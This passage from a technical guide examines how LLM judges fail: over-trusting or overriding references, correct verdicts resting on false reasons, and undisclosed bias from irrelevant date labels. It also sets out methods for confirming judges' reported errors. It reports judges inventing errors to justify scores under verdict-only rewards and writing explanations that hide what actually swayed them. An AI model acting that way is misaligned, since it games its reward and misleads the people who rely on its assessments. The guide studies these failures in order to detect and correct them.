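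The claim about newer models is based on GPT-5.2, which Sun and colleagues tested on answering questions, not on judging answers. When they told it to answer only from a passage, it did about 31 points worse if the passage contradicted its knowledge in an implausible way, which suggests that it might override a strange reference. But when they told it to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% if the passage contained a plausible contradiction. In that test, GPT-5.2 relied too much on its prompt, which is the opposite of ignoring a reference. The swapped-reference results for GPT-5 are more direct evidence, and they point to an improvement.

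Conflicts also seem to be much rarer in ordinary use than in a test that creates them on purpose. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) checked 30 verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error, in which the judge ignored the reference and relied on its own knowledge. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 17%.

The damage depends on the size of the gap and how often conflicts occur. If 3% of references contradict what a judge learned in training, a gap of 37 points lowers its overall accuracy by only about one point. But those errors fall on the questions where the reference matters most, such as those about a new law, a changed price or the rules of an invented world. A judge used to check whether a chatbot states a company's current prices correctly could be badly wrong despite excellent average accuracy on public benchmarks.

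### When the reference is incomplete or wrong

A judge that always follows the reference will reject correct responses when the reference is incomplete or out of date. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared a judge's verdicts on 624 answers with human judgments of the facts. The judge, which saw only the references, accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones. In most of the 66 cases, the list of acceptable answers was incomplete.

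When such a judge reports a match, it is usually right, but a reported mismatch is much weaker evidence of an error.

Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm around this asymmetry. It works as follows:

1. A model searches Wikipedia using only the question, then writes a short note of the relevant facts. It doesn't see the response, so the response can't influence which evidence it finds.
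2. A judge receives the question, the references, the note and the response, and fills in a fixed form.
3. If the response matches a reference, a program accepts it without consulting the note.
4. Otherwise the note decides. If the note is silent and the response clearly differs from the reference, the program falls back on the judge's own knowledge.
5. The program lowers the score if the judge finds a false statement about the very thing the question asked.

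They then tested FactForm on new answers. The first column below shows the average score for wrong answers, and the second shows the average number of points correct answers lost, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower is better.

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with references only | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
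| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm wrongly penalised far fewer correct answers than the simpler judge, but it gave more credit to wrong ones and cost about four times as much per answer. However, the simpler judge made fewer errors on answers that the dataset's own labels marked as correct. When references are complete and current, it is hard to do better than checking whether an answer matches them.

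Many reference answers are unreliable. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in their dataset were factually correct. In the study by Baan and colleagues, a classifier marked about 30% of the questions as time-sensitive, and removing them raised every model's accuracy by a few points. The classifier was too cautious, since it also removed questions whose answers don't change, such as who played James Bond in a particular film. Still, anyone who reuses an old question set should check its references before attributing errors to the models.

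### Proofs built on a false premise

A single reference solution can't settle whether a proof is valid, because a valid proof may take another route and a flawed one may have all the steps the grader expects. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had experts grade more than 1,300 model-written proofs of university-level problems, with full credit for complete proofs that took a different route from the reference solution. They then had seven judges grade the same proofs with rubrics that the experts had refined.

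Some proofs assumed something the problem didn't grant. One was supposed to cover arbitrary graphs but assumed the graph was finite, which made the argument much easier. Another assumed the result it was meant to prove. The experts took off points for false premises like these, whereas the judges often gave partial credit for persuasive structure or for following the prompt. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

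A stricter rubric, which required judges to penalise proofs that used advanced theorems without deriving them, made little difference. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts' scores went from 0.69 to 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the judge's own standards largely override the rubric. However, the experts graded only with the more permissive rubric, which weakens this evidence. A judge that followed the stricter rubric perfectly might have agreed with them less.

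To catch a false premise, it makes sense to have the judge list each assumption the proof relies on and quote the words of the problem that grant it. If the judge gives no quotation, or one that isn't in the problem, the assumption needs a closer look.

### When an official record has gaps

Newer judges can also trust supplied information too much. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice that a response cites an outdated document. In each of its 48 cases, taken from the official index of internet standards, a newer document had replaced an older one.

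In each case, the response cited the old document for a date after it had been replaced. The judge received the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but no sentence that mentioned the replacement. In some runs, it also received a line from a record of which documents were still in force. Shah and colleagues had deleted half of the replacements from this record, so in 24 cases it wrongly listed the old document as in force.

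The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught. A catch counted only if the judge gave the right reason.

| Judge | With the two texts only | With the incomplete record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

All four judges did worse with the extra information. When the record was complete, they caught nearly every outdated citation, but so would a program that looked each one up. A judge that repeats whatever the record contains adds little to such a program, because both miss the same errors.

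Changing "in force" to the true statement "no replacement recorded" didn't help. Calling the record an unverified note, or warning that it was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. These changes also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

In most of the misses, the judges flagged no problem. Shah and colleagues also tested giving the judges an option to flag a conflict between the record and the other evidence. Gemini did so in 14 of the 24 cases, but the other three judges rarely or never did.

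In the swapped-reference study, by contrast, many judges ignored a false reference. The two studies used different judges and different kinds of errors. The claim that Bing Russell is Mowgli's enemy contradicts something that most models reliably get right, but few models are likely to be as reliable about which internet standard was in force on a given date. A reasonable guess is that judges are most likely to ignore a reference when it is absurd and to follow it when the error is subtle. A team's own references are more likely to contain subtle errors than absurd ones.

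### References that the judge writes itself

If there is no reference, a judge can solve the task first and then grade responses against its own solution. This helped in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4 judged mathematics better with a reference solution it had written itself. It wrote the solution separately, so mistakes in the responses couldn't mislead it while it was solving the problem.

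But a judge can't write a reliable reference for a question it can't answer. GPT-5's own answers differed from the dataset's references on 351 of the 1,000 NQ-Open questions that Lee and colleagues used, and on 100 of the 1,000 science questions. Some of these differences must come from flaws in the dataset's references, since references are often incomplete. Even so, replacing them with GPT-5's answers would change which answers count as correct for about a third of the NQ-Open questions.

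In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges depend on a reference answer from an outside source. Half of the 2,000 responses in their test were correct, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Without the reference, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 83.3% to 75.0%. The judges didn't write their own reference answers first, and doing so might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

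The swapped-reference test can't reveal this problem, because a judge will nearly always follow a reference that it wrote, which matches the answer it would give anyway. The judge may then write "The response contradicts the reference" in a critique, which sounds as if the reference came from an independent source but means only that the response differs from the judge's own answer.

The model should write the reference answer before it sees any response, and the reference should be labeled with its source. A program or an expert should confirm the answer where possible. Otherwise, a different model can solve the same task, and a person can review the questions where the two models disagree. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than confirmation by a program or an expert, because both models may have learned the same mistake. Retrieved facts need similar care, since Feng and colleagues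 found that a loosely worded note could lead FactForm to accept a wrong answer.

### A procedure for checking a judge

The first three steps test the judge before a team relies on it. The others apply while it is grading.

1. **Create the swaps.** Choose about 100 questions like those the judge will grade, and confirm their references. Write a false reference for each, some plausible and some absurd. Include the kind of conflict you expect in real use. If a shop has just extended its return period from 30 days to 45, for example, use the old figure as one reference and the new one as the other.
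2. **Run the four pairings.** Write one response to match each reference. Have the judge grade every pairing in a separate call, using the prompt you will use in practice. Count a verdict as right if it follows the reference in the prompt.
3. **Calculate the gap, and look at each pairing.** If the judge rejects responses that match the swapped reference, it is probably demanding that they also be true. If it accepts the original answer after the swap, it is probably grading from memory. A hundred questions are enough to distinguish a gap of 3 points from one of 37, but not from one of 6. Repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.
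4. **Make the judge copy before it grades.** Have it copy out the reference word for word in one field and the response's final answer in another. A program then compares the first copy with the real reference and searches the response for the second, using the matching tiers from the previous section. If either copy is wrong, discard the verdict and run the judge again.
5. **Compare the two copies with each other.** A program can do this for dates, numbers and many names. It would have flagged the football verdict at once, because the judge reported a match between two different dates. This step is necessary because a judge can copy the reference perfectly and still override it. Treat different wording as a reason to look again and not as proof of an error, since two names can refer to the same person.
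6. **Grade again without the reference.** In a separate call, ask whether the response is correct, and give the judge any source documents but not the reference. If the two verdicts differ, either the reference or the judge's knowledge may be wrong. The judge should also have a field for reporting that the reference looks wrong, but an empty field is weak evidence that the reference is right.
7. **Send conflicts to a person.** The person should look up the answer before reading the judge's argument. If the reference is wrong, correct it and regrade every response to that question. This can be a lot of work. On the 998 new answers in the FactForm study, FactForm disagreed with at least one of three reference-only judges on 167, or 17%. If there are too many conflicts to review, start with the questions that have the most, because one bad reference can produce false complaints about every model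 in the comparison.

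## Correct verdicts that rest on false reasons

A judge can quote the response accurately, follow the reference and return the right verdict, but still give bad reasons for it. This combination has its own cell in the verdict-and-reasons table in the first section. Teams easily overlook it because they usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts.

High agreement with people is weak evidence about the critiques, especially when the judge only has to choose between two responses. Suppose a judge recognises the better response in half of all pairs and guesses in the rest. Half of its guesses will be right, so it agrees with people 75% of the time. In general, if all the wrong verdicts come from guessing, there should be about one lucky verdict for each wrong one:

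share of correct verdicts that are lucky = (1 − accuracy) / accuracy

This gives 33% for a judge with 75% accuracy, 11% at 90% and 54% at 65%.

A judge can do better than guessing by relying on a superficial cue. If people prefer the longer response in 70% of pairs, a judge that always picks the longer one will agree with them 70% of the time. It may still write critiques about accuracy and clarity.

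### Measuring spurious correctness

Lai and colleagues measured how often the reasons behind correct verdicts are unsound. They studied judges of the kind that developers use to train other models, on three benchmarks of response pairs. The method has three steps:

1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation for each pair. HelpSteer3 includes comments from human reviewers, which Gemini merges into one explanation. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference record only which response won, so Gemini is told the winner and writes reasons for it.
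2. The judge compares the two responses and explains its choice.
3. Gemini picks out the deciding factors in the reference explanation and passes the judge's explanation if it names them.

spurious correctness = correct verdicts whose reasons fail / all correct verdicts

Spurious correctness is calculated over correct verdicts only. The table gives each judge's accuracy, then its spurious correctness. RRM-32B is a specialised judge, and Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model.

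| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7%, 59.0% | 88.5%, 36.7% | 65.1%, 62.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1%, 40.0% | 87.9%, 20.1% | 65.2%, 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5%, 37.9% | 90.6%, 16.2% | 64.5%, 40.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 76.0%, 11.7% | 92.6%, 3.4% | 64.7%, 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 79.9%, 12.5% | 93.1%, 5.1% | 68.7%, 8.7% |

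These judges are about equally accurate, but they differ greatly in how often their reasons fail. In 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, RRM-32B would return about 747 correct verdicts, and its reasons would fail for about 441 of them.

These figures cover more than false claims, because Gemini's instructions were to fail any explanation that invented something, was too vague or missed the deciding factor. RRM-32B's 59.0% therefore includes reasons that were true but beside the point.

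A model, Gemini, also did the checking. Lai and colleagues had people check 53 of Qwen3-14B's explanations, and Gemini's decisions matched theirs well, with an F1 score of 0.90. But those people used the same references, so the agreement doesn't show that the references were right.

On two of the benchmarks, Gemini wrote the references after learning the answer, and it was prompted to fall back on tone, brevity or formatting if it found no important difference. This is close to the after-the-fact justification that the study was meant to detect. The problem matters most on PPE-Preference, where no judge agreed with more than about 70% of the human labels and some of those labels may have no good reason behind them.

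### When such judges train other models

Lai and colleagues used two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, to train copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, the judge compared the small model's response with one that another model had written in advance. The small model received a reward of 1 if the judge preferred its response and −1 otherwise.

The rewards rose steadily with both judges. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the small model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1, but with RRM-32B, its performance collapsed. The model may have learned to produce superficial features that RRM-32B rewarded, but the two judges differ in other ways too.

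A second, better-controlled experiment trained Qwen3-14B as a judge in two ways, with the same data and settings, and then used each version to train the small model.

| Version of the Qwen3-14B judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness | Average score of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
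| Rewarded only if the reasons also passed | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Rewarding the judge only for its verdicts made its reasons worse, which fits Shao and colleagues' concern about their proof judge. But the small model did no worse with the trained judge than with the untrained one, so bad reasons don't always noticeably hurt performance.

Lai and colleagues also found that, across all their judges, the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and sound reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained model's performance, depending on the benchmark. For accuracy alone, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.38. The gap is large, but it comes from only a handful of judges, and RRM-32B's collapse could account for much of it.

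### Matching a judge's reasons with human ones

A pass or fail grade hides when an explanation is partly right, so Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give partial credit in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They had GPT-5 split the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate, specific reasons and drop vague remarks and duplicates. They kept only response pairs with three to seven reasons.

The judge lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another model scores how well each of these reasons matches each human reason, from 0 to 1. A program then finds the best set of matches, using each reason only once, so a broad remark like "B is more accurate" can't earn credit for identifying several specific errors.

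rationale consistency = total score of the matches / number of human reasons

The final figure is the average over all pairs.

In one case, a user wanted ads for a game called Tips that mentioned playing in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. People preferred response B and gave four reasons: response A never named the game, used hashtags and ran over 100 characters, while B left out playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B, but o3's explanation matched three of the four reasons and o3-mini's matched none.

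One of o3-mini's reasons was that B describes its ads as "Under 100 Characters" and A doesn't mention a count. That is true, but o3-mini seems to have trusted B's heading without counting the characters. A consistency of zero therefore doesn't mean that the reasons are false.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models and found that o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. The measure seems fairly stable, since replacing the model that did the matching hardly changed the scores. Models also ranked similarly on creative writing, where different people had written the reasons.

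### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with this reward:

reward = outcome × average precision

The outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Average precision depends on which of the judge's reasons match a human reason and how high they are on its list:

average precision = sum of the precision at each matching reason / number of human reasons

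The precision at a reason is the share of matches among the judge's reasons up to and including that one. Suppose people gave four reasons, and the judge also lists four, of which two match:

| Positions of the two matches | Average precision | Reward if the verdict is right | Reward if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1/1 + 2/2) / 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 | 0.42 | 0 |
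| 3 and 4 | (1/3 + 2/4) / 4 | 0.21 | 0 |

Rationale consistency would be 0.5 in every row if the matches were perfect, because it does not depend on the order of the reasons. The reward encourages the judge to put its best reasons first but does little to discourage false ones. When the matches are in positions 1 and 2, the reward is 0.50 whether the other two reasons are true, invented or absent.

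Wang and colleagues had to reward the judge for both its reasons and its verdict. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge returned verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. Rewarding only the verdict lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while rewarding both raised it to 0.37.

Rewarding only verdicts also made the critiques harder to check. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge made more remarks like "the code has a logical error" without saying where the error was. An auditor may find few provably false claims in such a critique simply because it contains few testable claims.

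### Assessing the argument without a human list

People's lists of reasons are rarely complete. If a judge notices a real error that the annotators overlooked, the reason earns no credit, just as if the judge had invented it. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem with DECERT, a method that assesses whether the critique's argument supports its verdict. It needs no reference explanation. It produces the three scores from their experiment with damaged judgments, each between 0 and 1:

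- **Soundness** measures whether the claims are true and follow from one another. A conclusion can't score higher than its weakest premise.
- **Coverage** measures whether the critique deals with the important differences between the responses. A model lists up to six of these before seeing any critique.
- **Decision support** measures whether the verified claims are enough to settle the verdict.

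DECERT calculates decision support using a weight for each criterion. For code and science, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. DECERT adds the weight if the critique establishes that the chosen response is better on that criterion, and subtracts it if the critique establishes that the response is worse. If the critique doesn't settle a criterion, DECERT uses the worst case and subtracts the weight.

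Suppose a critique proves only that the chosen response is more correct. The total is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, so the reasons don't guarantee the verdict. If the critique also proves that the response follows the instructions better, the total is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, so the reasons do guarantee it. This rule can be too strict, because most people would accept a wrong final answer in the other response as reason enough for the verdict.

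DECERT then combines the three scores:

quality = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3)

Scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 give a quality of 0.43, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.63. Thoroughness therefore can't make up for unsound claims in a critique.

Sun and colleagues used these scores to train small judges. The share of reasons whose conclusion didn't follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. The reasons also became more like human ones (average precision rose from 0.21 to 0.26), even though the training used no human reasons.

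DECERT is the better starting point for finding false claims, because it checks each claim and doesn't penalise a valid reason that people missed. But models do all the checking, and the model that lists the important differences misses most of them. A team that has human reasons can use them to see what a critique missed, but it should check any reason in the critique that doesn't match them against the response before calling it false.

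### A test with a known right reason

Ordinary pairs of responses differ in many ways, so people can disagree about which difference decided the verdict. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) uses pairs with one planted error. GPT-4o expanded the correct answer to a question and wrote a flawed version of it with an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overclaim or a missing condition.

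Seven judges compared the answers. Whenever a judge chose the right one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether the judge had named the planted error in its explanation. An explanation failed if the judge gave only a generic reason or named a different error.

Of 700 explanations, 622 (89%) passed. A person reviewed all 78 failures and decided that 10 should have passed, raising the pass rate to about 90%. That person could see the model's labels, so the review was not fully independent. Still, the failure rate of about one in ten is close to the rate Lai and colleagues found for the strongest judges in the table above.

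The results were worse on 245 harder questions, each missed by at least one judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations passed for 44.4% of its correct verdicts, compared with 83.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the 95% intervals run from 11% to 78% for Flash and from 50% to 100% for Pro, so chance could explain the gap.

GPT-4o-mini's explanations passed for 75.0% of its correct verdicts on these questions, but few of its verdicts were correct. Li and colleagues multiplied this pass rate by the model's accuracy and found that it gave both the right verdict and the right reason in only 20.3% of cases, compared with 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The combined rate is more useful for choosing a judge because it also accounts for wrong verdicts.

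### Ruling against listed evidence

A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by collecting the right evidence but returning the wrong verdict. The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* could label a claim "conflicting" if there was important evidence on both sides. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about long use of N95 masks by people with lung disease. A panel of three models still returned "refuted", with an average confidence of 96%.

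In the experiment mentioned earlier, where judges listed the evidence first, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts on claims with mixed evidence, and in 18 of them its list included evidence against the verdict. The same happened in 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts. In these cases, the judges typically listed two items against the verdict.

Writing the list first helped somewhat. GPT-5.6 Terra gave one-sided verdicts on mixed evidence 18% of the time, down from 29%. But it also labeled one-sided evidence as conflicting 20% of the time, up from 9%.

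In a separate test, the judges were asked only whether there was evidence on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of 44 cases where it had earlier given a one-sided verdict, and quoted evidence from both sides. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. The question may have drawn their attention to the conflict, so the test doesn't show that they had noticed it while judging.

The study's labels are also uncertain. When two reviewers checked 20 of the claims, they agreed on the right label for only 10.

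### What a critique shows about how the judge decided

An auditor can check whether the claims in a critique are true and whether they support the verdict, but neither check shows that the claims led the judge to its verdict.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant labels sway AI judges. Six judges compared two answers to the same question, one labelled as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then compared the same answers with the labels swapped. On factual questions from Reddit, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 than when it was labelled 1950, but none of its explanations mentioned the date.

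Three of the other judges never mentioned it on these questions either. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned it in about half of their explanations, but their verdicts still shifted by more than 30 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found the same pattern earlier in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are old models, and each comparison in the newer study used only 100 pairs, so current judges may behave differently.

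Every claim in such an explanation could be true. The chosen answer may well be clearer and more detailed, as the judge wrote, even if the date decided the verdict.

Making the judge commit to its evidence before it scores can reduce this problem. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source text, and then score the responses using only those notes, which they could no longer edit. This made the judges much less sensitive to misleading labels. A label could still influence which evidence a judge writes down, so it is best to remove labels from the prompt.

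A judge that gives a wrong verdict may still have had the information to get it right. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 64 open-weight judges and often found signs in a model's internal activations of which response was better, even when its verdict favoured the worse one. But reading the activations gave no advantage on two tasks where judges scored one response at a time against a rubric.

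The most direct way to test whether a reason affected the verdict is to change the response and run the judge again. Sun and colleagues edited about 1,000 responses, changing one important issue in each. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B judge updated its assessment of that issue only 64.5% of the time, and it repeated a claim that was no longer true 34.0% of the time. After training with DECERT, these figures were 88.9% and 11.1%.

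Anyone who runs a judge can do a small version of this test. When the judge rejects a response and cites a unit error, they can correct only the units and have it grade both versions several times, since verdicts can vary from run to run. If the judge usually accepts the corrected version, the unit error probably mattered. If its critique still cites a unit error, it is probably misreading that part of the response. If it rejects the corrected version for a new reason, it is worth checking whether that reason is real, because the judge may be producing reasons for a verdict it would have given anyway.

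## Confirming a reported error before counting it

Before a team counts a judge's complaints, it should check which of the reported errors are real. The strongest evidence comes from a program that tests the claim directly, for example by running the code on the input that supposedly breaks it. If there is nothing to run, someone can correct the alleged error and see whether the response improves. Asking a second model whether the error is real gives the weakest evidence, but it can be done for almost any claim and is often the only option.

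### Testing the claim by program

A program can test a complaint only if the complaint is specific. It can test "The function returns 0 for an empty list, but the task requires an error message" by running the function on an empty list, but it can't test "The function mishandles edge cases" because that doesn't specify an input. For each alleged bug, the judge should therefore state the input, what the code does with it and what the task requires instead.

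The program then runs the code on that input. If the code already does what the judge said was required, the error is invented. If it doesn't, the error is real, provided the judge stated the requirement correctly. The requirement has to be checked against the task or human-written tests, because a judge that invents a requirement will also describe an expected output that matches it.

Arithmetic is easier to check because a calculator can redo the disputed step. A plan checker carries out a plan's actions one at a time and stops at the first one whose preconditions don't hold. If the judge reports that action 7 is impossible and the checker carries it out, the reported error is false.

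Claims about proofs are harder to test, but sometimes a judge can support one with a counterexample. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample that overturned an expert's label. The proof included the claim that if a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, then every cut must run all the way across. The counterexample is a two-by-two square with one full-width rectangle on top and two unit squares underneath. No three of these pieces share a corner, but the cut between the two unit squares stops halfway up.

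Anyone can check this by hand, but the experts who built the test set had labelled the proof valid. Nie and colleagues re-examined the set and changed five of its 42 "valid" labels to "invalid".

### What a proof kernel adds

Some proofs are written in a formal language that a computer can check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. If the kernel accepts a proof, any complaint that one of its steps is invalid is false.

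But the kernel only shows that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an agent running GPT-5.2 translated 227 graduate-level statements into Lean. Lean could process 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% were faithful. A judge that reviews formal mathematics therefore has to assess the statement too, and its complaints about the statement can be false.

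Che and colleagues built a tool that tests such complaints in three ways:

- It searches for a counterexample to the statement as written.
- It replaces the conclusion with "false" and tries to prove the result. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other and the statement is empty.
- It removes each assumption in turn and checks whether the proof still works. If so, the assumption was unnecessary, and someone may have added it by mistake.

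One of the paper's examples is the statement that n − m + m = n for natural numbers with m ≤ n. Suppose a judge reports that the condition m ≤ n is unnecessary. The tool removes the condition and tries n = 0 and m = 1. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so the left side is 0 + 1 = 1, while the right side is 0. The condition is therefore needed, and the report is false. The test took 0.4 seconds.

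Che and colleagues ran these tests on 1,527 statements already labeled for faithfulness. They also asked the model Qwen3.5-122B to judge them. The judge's row leaves out 40 statements for which the model gave no usable verdict.

| Source of the flag | Statements flagged | Flags that were right | Share of unfaithful statements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample or contradictory assumptions | 47 | 96% | 5% |
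| The same, plus unnecessary assumptions | 85 | 88% | 8% |
| Model judge | 906 | 87% | 87% |

The tests were precise but found very few of the unfaithful statements. Most of the ones they missed were true and consistent but differed from the original problem, for example because a quantifier was in the wrong place. No program can detect that without comparing the statement with the original problem.

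The evidence therefore added little to the judge. Including it in the prompt left the judge's accuracy at about 84%. Letting the strict evidence overrule the judge changed only seven verdicts, five of them for the better. The other two statements were labelled faithful, but both are false at n = 0, a case the reference version excludes, so it's hard to call the kernel wrong about them.

The kernel was more useful on the graduate-level statements, where the judge performed poorly. The judge flagged 78 of the 143 statements and was right about 40, while the broader kernel tests flagged eight and were right about seven. A team that uses such tests should treat a counterexample as near-proof of a fault, but the complaint remains unresolved if the tests find nothing.

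Any program can also be given the wrong thing to test. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a checker that passed all 42 of its own test cases but received the wrong subproblems from the model it was checking and never saw the final answer. Every failure the paper catalogues came from a fault of this sort rather than from the checker's judgement. The inputs and expected outputs should come from the task or a person, never from the model under test.

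### Correcting the error and comparing

If a judge calls a translation awkward or an explanation confusing, there is nothing to run. But someone can make the correction and compare the two versions. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, did this for translations, using open-weight models that are now old. The same model carries out the first three steps:

1. It lists the errors in a translation, with the location, type and severity of each.
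2. For each error, it rewrites the translation to correct only that error.
3. It compares each rewritten version with the original, once in each order, because the order can sway its choice.
4. A program drops every error whose correction brought no improvement, and calculates the score from the rest. A critical error costs 25 points, a major one 5 and a minor one 1, up to a total of 25. An error counts half if the two comparisons disagree.

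In one example, a translation reads "Jerry went to the bookstore" where the source says Mike. Changing "Jerry" to "Mike" improves the translation, so the error stays on the list.

Lu and colleagues tested eight models on 106,758 translated segments. The filter removed between about a quarter and three-fifths of the alleged errors, depending on the model. Agreement with human scores for individual segments then rose for every model, by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. Rankings of whole translation systems improved for seven of the eight models, by 0.4 to 5.8 points. Removing errors at random made the segment scores worse, so the improvement didn't come only from counting fewer errors.

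The evidence that the remaining errors were real is much weaker. Lu and colleagues measured how much of the text that a model marked as wrong had also been marked by human annotators. After filtering, this share rose for all eight models, but by no more than 1.4 percentage points, and the best model reached only 21.4%. Some of the errors that only the models marked may be real, since human annotators often disagree about translations, but the filter left many doubtful ones in place.

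The filter also more than tripled the output, adding about 109 tokens per segment to the original judge's about 47. An ordinary translation metric could replace the model in step 3 with similar results, but most of the extra output came from the rewriting.

### Why "no improvement" doesn't mean "not real"

A correction can fail to improve a response even when the error is real, because the model may rewrite the response badly. With Tower-7B, a small translation model, the corrected version scored higher on both of two automatic metrics in 40% of cases, and the original scored higher on both in 30%.

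The error may also be too small to matter next to a larger one. Human annotators marked two mistakes in the translation "Please ask, what is the order situation now?" The major one was "Please ask", which should have been "May I ask", and the minor one was "situation", which should have been something like "status". Correcting only "situation" leaves the sentence plainly wrong, so a model could easily rate it no better than before. Most of the errors that the filter dropped were minor, which suits Lu and colleagues' aim of keeping the errors that affect quality.

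An invented error can also pass the test. If a judge wrongly claims that a paragraph contradicts itself, the rewritten paragraph may still be clearer than the original, and the comparison will favour it. If the model has misread a word in the source, it will change the translation to fit its misreading and then rate the new version higher.

Repair is therefore better at showing whether a complaint matters than whether it is true. A team that counts real errors should label a dropped complaint "unconfirmed" rather than "false". Repair is a much stronger check when a program makes the comparison. If code fails a test, then passes after an edit that changes only the alleged bug, the bug was real.

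### Why a second model can help

A model can confirm a reported error by examining one particular place in the response, whereas finding the error requires searching the whole response. A model might therefore be able to check complaints that it couldn't have reliably produced itself.

Nie and colleagues tested this idea with GPT-OSS-120B on solutions to research-level mathematics problems. When the model judged whole solutions, it gave a flawed one a higher rejection score than a valid one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it judged single alleged errors, it scored a serious error above a minor or invented one 90% of the time. The difference is large, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because people labelled the solutions while another model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the alleged errors.

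A second model that checks the reported errors will also make mistakes, rejecting some real errors and confirming some invented ones. Suppose a judge reports 100 errors, of which 70 are real, and the second model confirms 90% of the real ones and 20% of the invented ones. It confirms 63 real errors and 6 invented ones, so 91% of the confirmed errors are real, up from 70%, but it also rejects 7 real errors. The new total of 69 is close to the 70 real errors reported because the 6 invented errors it confirmed nearly offset the 7 real ones it rejected.

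### How DeepSeek trained a judge to stop inventing errors

*DeepSeekMath-V2*, whose meta-verification the first section introduced, contains the most complete account of how to build such a second check. Shao and colleagues began by training a judge only on scores. Experts gave each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the judge earned:

reward = format × (1 − |judge's score − experts' score|)

The format term is 1 if the critique has the right layout and 0 otherwise. Suppose a proof leaves out a minor case and the experts gave it 0.5. A judge that gives 0.5 earns the full reward of 1 whether it reports the missing case or invents a sign error in the third line. If the judge can tell that a proof is weak but can't locate the flaw, inventing one may be the easiest way to justify the right score.

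Shao and colleagues fixed this in three steps:

1. Experts read the judge's critiques and scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported issues existed and justified the score.
2. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict the experts' scores. It had to list the faults in a critique before scoring it.
3. They trained the judge again with the meta-verifier's score as a third term:

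reward = format × score × meta-verification

The reward is the product of the three terms, so it is zero if any term is zero. If the meta-verifier correctly identifies the sign error as invented, the judge's reward is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. Averaging the terms would still give the judge 0.67.

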